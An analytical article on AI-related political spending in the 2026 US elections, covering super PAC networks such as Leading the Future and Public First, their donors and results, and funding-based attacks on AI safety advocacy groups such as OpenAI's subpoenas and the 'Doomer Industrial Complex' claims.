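The industry's main goal in the 2026 elections was to elect a Congress that would override state AI laws. Leading the Future, its largest network of super PACs, wants a single federal framework in place of stricter state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. A rival network, Public First, opposes any federal freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards. The groups that favoured regulation outspent the industry in federal races, though they had never come close to doing so in the lobbying over California's bills. But they had hardly started spending when SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law, and the candidate who received the largest share of their money lost.

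### Leading the Future

Fortune (2025) reported that the network began in August 2025 with a promised $100 million and a plan to support friendly candidates in both parties. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, and shares a strategist with it. Nearly all of its disclosed money comes from four people. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Ron Conway, an investor who helped Newsom during the 2021 recall, gave $500,000.

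The lead committee passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. In mid-October, another committee, Building the Future, started running ads for candidates who favour data centres. The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors.

The full budget of Leading the Future's network is hard to establish. The super PAC said that it and its affiliates, including non-profits, had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). The super PAC itself had raised a little over $50 million by the end of that year (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The rest may be pledges or gifts to the non-profits.

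Brockman's gifts were personal, and they are a poor guide to what OpenAI wanted from the states. The company endorsed Illinois's audit requirement eight months after his first gift. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that he later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to the network, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. That gift would have matched what Andreessen or Horowitz gave.

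### Public First and the source of its money

Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the Public First network, which they announced in November 2025. Its parent is Public First Action, a 501(c)(4). The network also has a lead super PAC, also called Public First, and a committee for each party: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans.

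Anthropic is the largest known donor. It announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026) and had given $40 million by August (Jenkins, 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Anthropic barred the group from spending the company's money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

Public First Action declines to name its donors other than Anthropic, although, as Transformer pointed out, it lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue. In mid-July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) still put Anthropic's contribution at $20 million, so the company's second gift probably came after the group announced its $80 million total in June. If so, other donors had given about $60 million by then. If the $80 million already included both of Anthropic's gifts, the others had given $40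 million.

The super PACs' disclosures provide only limited evidence. By 30 September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.74 million (Transformer, *Jobs and Democracy PAC*, 2026) and the lead committee had raised $4.91 million (Transformer, *Public First*, 2026). The lead committee transferred $4.05 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Counting that money only once, the two raised $21.6 million.

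| Source of the two committees' money | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, the non-profit | $16.40 million | 76% |
| Anthropic staff, including chief executive Dario Amodei | $3.25 million | 15% |
| Everyone else | $1.95 million | 9% |

Amodei gave $1 million. The largest gift from a named donor outside the AI companies was $500,000, from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at UC Berkeley. The philanthropic share could therefore range from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent, depending on who gave to the non-profit.

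Anthropic's condition suggests that the $16.40 million came from the undisclosed donors, who had given more than enough to cover it. But if Anthropic's money pays for a non-profit's lobbying and staff, the non-profit can spend more of its other money on elections. Gifts from Anthropic's staff are also hard to classify, because an Anthropic researcher may worry about catastrophic AI risk as much as any philanthropist, but also works for a company with a commercial interest in how governments regulate its rivals.

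The named donors include no established AI safety foundations, which is expected given the limits on charitable money. Curi describes Coefficient Giving as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups but reports no gift from it to these committees.

### The groups that joined later

Two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. By October it had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and 501(c)(4), according to Curi. Its donors include AI company employees, two teachers' unions and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, created a similar group, Tomorrow Together.

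Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, calls both groups "AI populists" and distinguishes them from the AI safety movement. The populists care more about who controls AI than about the technology itself, and they want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who takes it. They and their ally Public First want similar laws for different reasons, as in Encode's alliance with the screen actors in California.

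Two smaller committees worked alongside Public First. Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, started You Can Push Back, and employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street funded Dream NYC.

Some of these donors gave in response to Leading the Future. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" had motivated him. He did not want AI companies to repeat what the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024. Leading the Future's early fundraising was meant to intimidate candidates, but it also helped the group's opponents raise money.

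### Why the published totals differ

By 6 November, groups that favoured regulation had spent $44.4 million on federal races and industry groups had spent $27.9 million, according to Gage, who uses Transformer's tracker. These figures cover independent expenditures, meaning money spent openly for or against a candidate. Public First's two party committees spent roughly $26 million of the $44.4 million, and Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and other allies spent the remaining $18 million or so. Not all of the $44.4 million was AI safety philanthropy.

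Citation Needed, a newsletter by the technology critic Molly White, gives a higher figure of $37.6 million for Leading the Future. That includes $2.5 million from Building the Future, which would explain a quarter of the difference if Transformer's list left that committee out.

The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Citation Needed's *Networks* put the industry network's spending at $24.7 million as of July. The network then spent about $10 million in the general election, according to a WIRED report cited in Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Those two sums already come to almost $35 million.

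Other totals measure different things. The largest is from Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), which reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and non-profits. That figure includes Anthropic's gifts, so it does not measure the opposition to regulation.

| Total | Whose figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $44.4 million against $27.9 million | Gage, from Transformer | Independent expenditures in federal races to 6 November, for and against regulation |
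| $37.6 million | Citation Needed | Leading the Future's independent expenditures |
| $48 million | Curi | Spending by safety groups and individual donors up to mid-October |
| $79 million | Stan, from White's tracker | Both sides' super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats |
| $80 million | Public First Action | Money the non-profit had raised by June, for any purpose |
| $125 million | Leading the Future | Money the network and its affiliates said they had raised in late 2025 |
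| More than $180 million | Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from the AI industry to both sides' committees and non-profits |

The amounts raised are much larger than the amounts spent, partly because Leading the Future still had more than $20 million at the end of the campaign. Non-profits can also spend on lobbying, staff and issue advertisements, none of which counts as an independent expenditure. The spending totals agree fairly well. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency and AI groups spent a combined $250 million, of which $170 million was cryptocurrency money. That leaves about $80 million for AI.

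By Transformer's figures, the groups that favoured regulation outspent the industry by 1.6 to 1. Using Citation Needed's figure for Leading the Future lowers the ratio to 1.2 to 1. In Sacramento, by contrast, the industry had perhaps four to six times as much money as the bills' sponsors.

Gage compiled these totals before the 3 December deadline for federal reports covering the final weeks of the campaign. Those reports are unlikely to change the spending figures much, because committees must disclose late independent expenditures within 24 hours. They matter more for information about donors, because Transformer's fundraising figures stop at the end of September.

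### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

The two networks spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic primary, according to Sledge. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, was running for a safe Democratic seat in Congress. Leading the Future targeted him because of the act and spent about $8.2 million against him. Public First's Democratic committee spent at least $13.2 million supporting him, and Transformer later counted $15.03 million. Three AI-focused committees, including Public First's, spent nearly $19 million in total supporting Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him.

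In June, Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher in a crowded field. If money alone decided such races, he should have won. He might have lost more heavily without the spending that supported him, and the attacks on him also made him better known. Bores said the race had shown that AI was a central political issue rather than a "minor or latent" one.

Leading the Future did not gain much either. According to Stan, Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry spent $8.2 million to replace one supporter of regulation with another. It may have cared more about frightening other politicians. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress saw a similar motive among Bores's backers, telling Fortune (2026) that they wanted to say they had "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

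Essentially all the money Leading the Future spent against candidates in the election went against Bores. If it meant to make an example of him, it did not follow through with similar spending against others. Curi also reports that the industry's side spent less than its opponents had expected, after appearing earlier in the year to favour veiled threats against candidates who wanted regulation. Sledge suggests that the Bores race drove the industry away from competitive contests, though he also blames the public's growing dislike of AI and data centres.

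The race took 81% of everything the pro-safety Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on candidates. The $15.03 million was also 30 times what the Center for AI Safety Action Fund paid in lobbying fees in 2024, when it was lobbying for SB 1047. Nobody knows whether the donors would have given that much to a lobbying campaign, and some may have been legally unable or unwilling to. But a small fraction of the money could have paid for a serious lobbying operation in several state capitals.

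### The November results

Both networks did well in the primaries overall. Of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported by July, 25 had won their primaries, two were still waiting for theirs and only Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois had lost, according to CNBC. A committee can improve its record by supporting candidates who are going to win anyway, as White shows Fairshake did. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

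The general election was harder for Leading the Future, which lost every competitive race where it backed a Republican.

| Group | Whom it backed or opposed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed three Republicans in competitive races: the South Carolina Senate seat, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st | All lost |
| Leading the Future | Backed Democrat Jared Moskowitz in Florida's 25th district | Won |
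| Public First | Backed four Democrats, in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California | All won |
| Public First | Backed five Republicans, in Texas (two), Alabama, Florida and Nebraska | Only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won |
| Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group | Backed Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa | All lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All six lost |
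| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All five lost |

Leading the Future spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate in November. It spent about $5 million, though spending trackers disagree on the exact sum. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

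Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.43 million on Public First's Democratic victories in Colorado, Ohio and Pennsylvania, less than a tenth of what it had spent on Bores. Gage also counts the California victory of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, among Public First's successes, but Transformer lists no spending on him by Jobs and Democracy PAC.

In July, Public First Action said it would spend $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress whom it considered supportive of AI safeguards. But the network's independent expenditures for Republicans rose by only $1.8 million between July and October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First* and its earlier count. The non-profit may have spent more of the money on advertisements that do not count as independent expenditures, or spent it later.

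### Separating the money from the Democratic wave

Democrats won both houses of Congress, gaining more than 40 House seats. They also took at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, including seats in states that Republicans had held for decades (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Gains this broad make it very difficult to credit any AI group with the results, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the Democratic wave are hard to separate.

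Party alone predicts nearly every result in the table above. Gage's account covers 23 races, excluding those where two groups took a side. A guess that every Democrat named would win and every Republican named would lose would have been right in 21 of them. The sample is biased because it leaves out the safe seats where Leading the Future's Republicans won, but party still leaves very little for the groups' money to explain.

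In Florida's 25th district, Public First, on the AI safety side, supported the Republican Scott Singer and spent $740,300 against another Republican in the race. Leading the Future, on the industry side, supported the Democrat, Moskowitz, who won. He most likely won because he was a Democrat in a very good year for Democrats.

The populists' 11 victories are less remarkable than they appear. They defeated only ten people, nine of them Republicans, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Husted lost even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate. Given the size of that sum, the AI groups' contribution is unlikely to have been decisive.

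Two of the 23 races went against the pattern. In Nebraska, Ricketts kept his seat with Public First's support, but the cryptocurrency industry had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent, an independent. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, lost after Guardrails Alliance campaigned against him. A national swing to the Democrats cannot explain his defeat, so it is the best evidence of the group's influence, though he could have lost for many other reasons. Neither Gage nor Stan compares the margins of candidates these groups supported with those of similar candidates they ignored, which would be necessary to show a more general effect.

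Very little of the money went to races whose outcome it could have changed. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

Voters cared about AI, at least in some form. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Those measures are better evidence of public feeling than the congressional results, because people voted on the subject directly and without party labels.

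Opposition to data centres is a separate issue from concern about catastrophic risk. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building data centres nearby, mainly because of the environment and quality of life. People can hold that view without having heard of safety frameworks or independent audits. The safety groups had done little to create the general dislike of AI companies, but they benefited from it.

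The Tech Oversight Project had catalogued more than 175 of the super PACs' ads by August and found that most did not discuss AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one ad that praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA" and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who won with the help of such ads might feel grateful to the donors, but could hardly claim that voters had endorsed the donors' views on AI.

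### Money in state races

According to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the tracker covers only federal elections, so its totals leave out the races most relevant to state bills. By August, more than $20 million in AI money had gone to state candidates, mostly from Meta and Google, according to the Tech Oversight Project's figures in Jenkins. The states where candidates received the most included Alabama, California, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, South Dakota and Texas.

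If all of that counts as industry money, the industry's total rises to between $48 million and $58 million, depending on the figure for Leading the Future, which is more than the safety side's $44.4 million. This comparison is rough, because the state figure is from August and the safety side also spent money on state races. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Larsen had spent millions on local and state races in California, though it does not connect all of that spending with AI.

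Meta had prepared to spend far more, $65 million, on candidates for state office. The online tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* attributes that sum to two committees, American Tech Excellence with $45 million and META California with $20 million, but lists both as dormant. It found only $1.9 million in spending by Meta's committees, which also include Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois. The tracker may have missed some spending, since states publish their records separately and in different forms. But Meta seems to have held back most of the money, at least at first.

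Leading the Future took less interest in state legislatures. It endorsed 18 Republican legislative candidates in eight states, of which only Utah had considered any of the five safety bills. It also spent $800,000 on Ty Masterson, who won the Republican primary for governor of Kansas, and promised $5 million to support Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

Public First also ran ads for Donalds, because he seemed to oppose Leading the Future's main goal, federal preemption of state AI laws. Donalds had also proposed federal rules for data centres and shown some support for Governor DeSantis's AI bill. The industry may have spent its $5 million on Donalds because he was likely to win, but he was not a reliable opponent of regulation.

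### What the election money did for state bills

Spending by the safety committees cannot explain the first two laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, about two months before Public First was announced, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December. The earliest contribution in Citation Needed's list of Public First's top donors is $50,000 on 24 December, and nearly all the large ones came in February 2026 or later.

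The industry's committees existed before both decisions. Leading the Future had its $50 million by the end of September 2025, and it sent $5 million to each of its party committees four days before Hochul signed. Its money could therefore have influenced the concessions in both states, though there is little direct evidence that it did.

Both networks were active by 2026, so Illinois is a better test. Leading the Future spent about $2.5 million there on two Democrats in congressional primaries, and Meta had its own committee for state races. If legislators had feared this money, some should have opposed SB 315 or at least avoided voting for it, but nobody in the House voted no. However, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, so legislators had less reason to expect punishment for voting yes. There is also no sign that Public First's money won votes.

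Utah's HB 286 failed before most of the election spending took place. Doug Fiefia later won his primary with $10,000 from Encode, but this shows only that an industry super PAC's endorsement was not enough for his opponent to win.

In covering the state races, Jenkins does not name any legislator who changed position on a bill because of either network. Such influence is hard to detect, because a legislator who drops a bill out of fear is unlikely to say so, and a bill that nobody introduces leaves no vote to study. The election results for the bills' authors are easier to see. Wiener won a seat in Congress, Fiefia won a seat in the Utah Senate, and Bores came close to winning a much more expensive race. Another legislator considering a safety bill could conclude from those results that it need not end a career.

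The election money could affect these state laws most through Congress, which could override them. The heavy Republican losses did not settle whether it will. Leading the Future points out that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, which in practice means votes from both parties. Public First backed Republicans for a similar reason, but most of the ones it backed lost. Leading the Future still has money and says it is preparing for 2028.

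## How opponents used the funding against the bills

While technology companies and investors spent money on lobbyists and elections, some opponents of the bills attacked the safety groups over their funding. These attacks began with SB 1047 in 2024 and reached Utah in 2026. They mainly affected how the press described the groups, but they also took up the groups' time, required legal work and led one group to lose a valuable stake in a company. There is no sign that they changed any legislator's vote.

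### Dan Hendrycks, Gray Swan and SB 1047

In July 2024 Pirate Wires reported that Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and had just launched publicly. The center's lobbying arm was a sponsor of SB 1047, and Hendrycks had testified for the bill on 2 July. Pirate Wires argued that he could profit from a market he was helping to create, because the bill required outside audits of the largest models. It also stressed that the center had received roughly $10 million in grants from Open Philanthropy.

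Hendrycks replied that the audits would be like those of an accounting firm such as PwC, checking whether a developer had done what it said it would, and that Gray Swan did not plan to offer them. Pirate Wires answered that an auditor would still need test data, which a Gray Swan product called Shade could help collect. This was reasonable, since SB 1047 would have required developers to test their models whoever did the audits. But Assembly committee staff, not Hendrycks's group, had made the audits mandatory, so he probably did not put them in the bill to find customers. Pirate Wires also corrected its claim that a new state agency would choose the auditors.

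In a statement on 25 July, Gray Swan (2024) said that it had no position on SB 1047 and would not become an auditing company. It also said that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. Astral Codex Ten values that stake at about $20 million. The value of a stake in such a young company is uncertain, but if the estimate is roughly right, the controversy cost Hendrycks several times what the Action Fund spent that year.

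The policy writer Dean Ball made a broader accusation in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, arguing that effective altruists had influenced the senator for years through their support for housing construction. Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to that cause, including $500,000 to California YIMBY, which sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. These grants show that Wiener and the foundation had allies in common, but they are poor evidence that anyone bought his views on AI, because the money went to housing groups and he already championed housing.

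A more direct attempt to influence Wiener cost nothing. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that a former girlfriend of his once explained AI risk to Wiener, after using the car ride to his office to work out what to say. She may well have helped persuade him, but it is hard to describe that conversation as buying a bill.

The critics also attributed the safety groups' influence to the absence of other advisers. Ball wrote that legislators had turned to these groups "if only because they were the only ones who showed up". *From the New World*, a newsletter that accused the movement of having hundreds of millions of dollars behind it, likewise said that academics and companies had seen little reason to approach legislators before SB 1047. Donors had paid for people who were available when Wiener sought help, and these remarks, coming from opponents, are good evidence that expertise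 mattered early on.

The accusations did not stop the legislature from passing SB 1047 in August, and none of the reasons Newsom gave for his veto concerned donors or Hendrycks. Fortune (2024) was still describing the alleged conflict of interest in November, although it also reported that Hendrycks had promised to sell his stake. The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53 the following year, but no published account gives Gray Swan as the reason.

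### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while Wiener was still negotiating SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) on Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (2025) reported that a sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's to his home at dinner time. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven non-profits received subpoenas. They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project, a one-person watchdog group.

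OpenAI issued the subpoenas in a lawsuit in which Elon Musk was trying to stop it from restructuring as a for-profit company. The non-profits had all criticised the restructuring. Encode had also filed an amicus brief (a written argument from someone outside the case) supporting some of Musk's points.

*OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduced all nine of OpenAI's requests to Encode. Five concerned dealings with Musk or his associates, and two of those also covered Meta, Mark Zuckerberg and the Future of Life Institute. Another concerned attempts to buy OpenAI, such as Musk's offer that February. The other three were much broader. OpenAI asked who had funded Encode, when and how much they gave. It also requested every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and all documents and communications about SB 53 "or its potential impact on OpenAI".

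Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He called subpoenas routine when an outside group gets involved in a lawsuit, and said lawyers usually start by asking for "all" documents and then negotiate. He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said the critics kept avoiding the "more-than-million-dollar question" of who was really funding them.

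Calvin said Musk had never funded Encode or spoken to it. Encode refused to hand over any documents, and Calvin said OpenAI did not respond to Encode's objection. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said he would happily have answered a simple question about Musk. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that Johnston's group had brought in less than $75,000 the previous year.

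Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk but not the request about SB 53, which had nothing to do with Musk's lawsuit. Kwon also said OpenAI had been asking "for some time" who funded Encode's work on both the bill and the lawsuit. Another group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, reportedly had to respond to a request about SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed almost a year earlier.

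Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and has since worked with several of the groups, said that Encode's brief already included information about its funding and that three of the other groups had not filed briefs. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field it was "really hard" to see how the requests were relevant.

The court also had doubts about how much evidence OpenAI was seeking. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that on 29 August a magistrate judge temporarily blocked further requests about Musk's offer and any involvement by Meta. The ruling did not settle whether Encode had to answer questions about SB 53.

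Calvin believes that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted by thezvi, suggested that the company might simply have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is plausible, but Kwon defended the requests and did not say the lawyers had gone too far.

Whatever OpenAI intended, the subpoenas burdened very small organisations. Encode had three full-time employees. It found lawyers willing to work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston could not get legal insurance afterwards, and at least one insurer cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. The request about SB 53, a bill meant to protect whistleblowers, could also have discouraged AI company employees from discussing the bill with Encode.

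Calvin told the San Francisco Standard about his subpoena in September, but he waited until October, after Newsom had signed SB 53, to describe it in detail, including its demand for his communications about the bill. He told Goldman he had not wanted the bill to become a story about Encode and OpenAI fighting. Most of the criticism that followed his full account fell on OpenAI, and some came from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power". The subpoenas raised the groups' costs, but the publicity probably hurt OpenAI more than it hurt the groups.

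### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its $1 billion

In the week that Kwon defended the subpoenas, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, also questioned the motives of AI safety advocates. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the groups said both men were trying to intimidate critics. Sacks went further in November, when he blamed Americans' distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by effective altruist billionaires, according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

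Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic. She had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a small group of donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds, was "by far" the largest donor.

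In a post preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, her total is about $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion, depending on which list of grants she starts with. She takes either $500 million or $883 million from public data and adds $665 million for the Future of Life Institute, which makes up 57% of the lower total and 43% of the higher one. Her map of the movement includes university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups.

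The $1 billion figure is believable as an estimate of everything donors have given to AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That implies donors gave $450 million to $750 million to AI safety in 2024 alone.

Only a small part of this money could have gone toward state bills. According to AlgorithmWatch, Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people want. Some of that research took place at OpenAI and Anthropic, Roytburg reports, which weakens the claim that the funding was a plot against the industry. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in 2022, before Wiener had introduced any AI safety bill.

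A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated that advocacy received less than 3% of AI safety funding. At that rate, less than $45 million of Weiss-Blatt's $1.5 billion total would have gone to advocacy, spread over several years and covering Congress as well as the states. The California sponsors had $6.42 million in known resources in 2024, about half of 1% of that total.

Research grants can still help advocacy indirectly, and some grants were closer to politics. *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026) cites a $500,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute to the Center for Humane Technology, partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups worried about existential risk. This is good evidence that a funder paid to coordinate what these groups said, but not that the grant changed public opinion.

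As evidence that donors had shaped American opinion of AI, Sacks pointed to polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in too many ways for donors to be the obvious explanation. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction risks the billionaires talk about. If the donors had shaped American opinion, Americans would probably worry more about extinction, the danger the donors were paying to publicise. Weiss-Blatt herself describes Stop AI, a group that blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, as volunteers without this kind of funding.

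In the statement that Roytburg quotes, Open Philanthropy did not dispute the $1 billion figure. It said that AI had "enormous potential" but also posed "unprecedented risks", and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage those risks. It answered the charge that it was against technology but did not say how much it spent on advocacy.

Sacks's accusation did not deter the states that passed laws, despite his large audience and position in the White House. In June, six months after Trump's order against state AI laws, Fortune (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI. Hochul and Pritzker, who signed safety laws after Sacks's post, were Democrats with little reason to listen to him.

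Larger figures have appeared since, including a Pirate Wires report that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism gave $1.25 billion in 2025 alone. That total seems to cover their giving to every cause, so it is even less useful as a measure of what they spent on AI bills.

### The donors behind the Utah campaign

In Utah, opponents accused Democrats' donors of promoting a Republican's bill. The Washington Examiner reported that Encode's money had historically come from "left-of-center grantmakers", and that its staff had worked for Democrats including Senator Alex Padilla and Scott Wiener. It noted that some staff listed their pronouns on LinkedIn. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, no longer listed an internship with the left-wing congresswoman Cori Bush, and old blog posts criticising immigration enforcement had disappeared from the group's website.

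The Examiner documented two foundation grants to Encode. For the Secure AI Project, it showed that Nick Beckstead and a colleague had worked for Moskovitz's foundation, but it did not identify a grant from the foundation to the project. Encode's Adam Billen replied that his group was nonpartisan and had supported Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration on the Take It Down Act, a federal law against sexual deepfakes. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said the project supported legislators of both parties.

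The Examiner article quotes the White House memo of 12 February, so it was published at least a week after the House paused the bill and cannot have caused the pause. It might have made Republican leaders less willing to bring the bill back, but House Speaker Mike Schultz cited national security, not donors.

The Dossier's *The AI Safety Racket*, a much more hostile article published after the session, called the Utah campaign "a sophisticated operation with a Republican mask". Yet it said the bill had failed only because the White House "pushed back forcefully". The Dossier was so keen to expose the donors that it would probably have given that exposure some of the credit for the bill's failure if it had seen any effect.

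Attacks like these could matter more in other Republican states, where a link to Democratic donors is a serious liability. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* extended the story to Nebraska and Tennessee, and The Dossier reported that both groups had registered to lobby on a nearly identical bill in Nebraska. But Axios reported that fear of angering the White House was already holding back AI bills in several Republican states, so any additional effect from stories about donors would be hard to detect.

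### Which criticisms hold up

The complaint about hidden funding is strongest against Public First Action, which campaigns for transparency but names no donor except Anthropic. It is weaker against Encode, whose website lists many of its funders. The Dossier also claims that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First, which calls itself a movement of "everyday people" and did not mention its funders on its website. If so, the people Humans First was trying to recruit had good reason to want to know about the connection.

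Build American AI, the industry non-profit in Leading the Future's network, does not have to name its donors either. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* criticises an article about the safety side's connections for quoting Build American AI's director without saying who funds the group. A fair rule would require both sides to name their donors publicly. OpenAI's subpoenas, by contrast, would have given the company the private messages of people who were trying to regulate it.

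The conflict-of-interest charge against Hendrycks had some merit until he gave up his stake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which is a more lasting concern. Coefficient Giving declined to comment to the newspaper, and Tallinn did not respond. A donor who has a stake in one AI company and funds groups seeking to regulate the whole industry has a financial interest that legislators should know about, even if the donor is sincerely worried about AI.

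Companies that lobbied against the bills had a larger financial interest, but it was obvious, while Fei-Fei Li's was less so. Fortune published her article against SB 1047, and Pelosi and the members of Congress who opposed the bill cited it. According to a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, none of them mentioned that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up.

The objection that foundations make policy without being accountable to anyone is more serious than the talk of plots. A few funders can decide which AI policy groups survive, and voters cannot remove those funders. Ball contrasted Wiener, who had turned to the Center for AI Safety, with the U.S. Senate, which heard from more than 150 people with varied views before its working group advised against rushing into heavy regulation. His criticism of how SB 1047 began is fair, but by the final votes California's legislators had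 heard from far more opponents than supporters, and committee staff had rewritten parts of the bill.

The objection to unaccountable money applies at least as strongly to the companies. Voters can't remove Marc Andreessen or Google's shareholders any more than they can remove the donors, and the industry had several times as much money in California. Elected officials also made the final decisions on all five bills, and they cut much of what the donors' groups wanted.

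Sacks made a different charge against Anthropic, accusing it of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of being "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", according to Gizmodo. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. Anthropic did help shape SB 53, and it said openly that the law would hold competitors to practices Anthropic already followed. It has also said that every AI company, including itself, needs more scrutiny, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported.

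The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible does not fit the order of events. Wiener and Alex Bores started their own bills, and Anthropic at first withheld its support from SB 1047. The laws also place their main duties on the largest developers, not on the start-ups that Sacks said they were damaging. OpenAI sought favourable rules too, backing a liability shield in Illinois a month before it endorsed SB 315.

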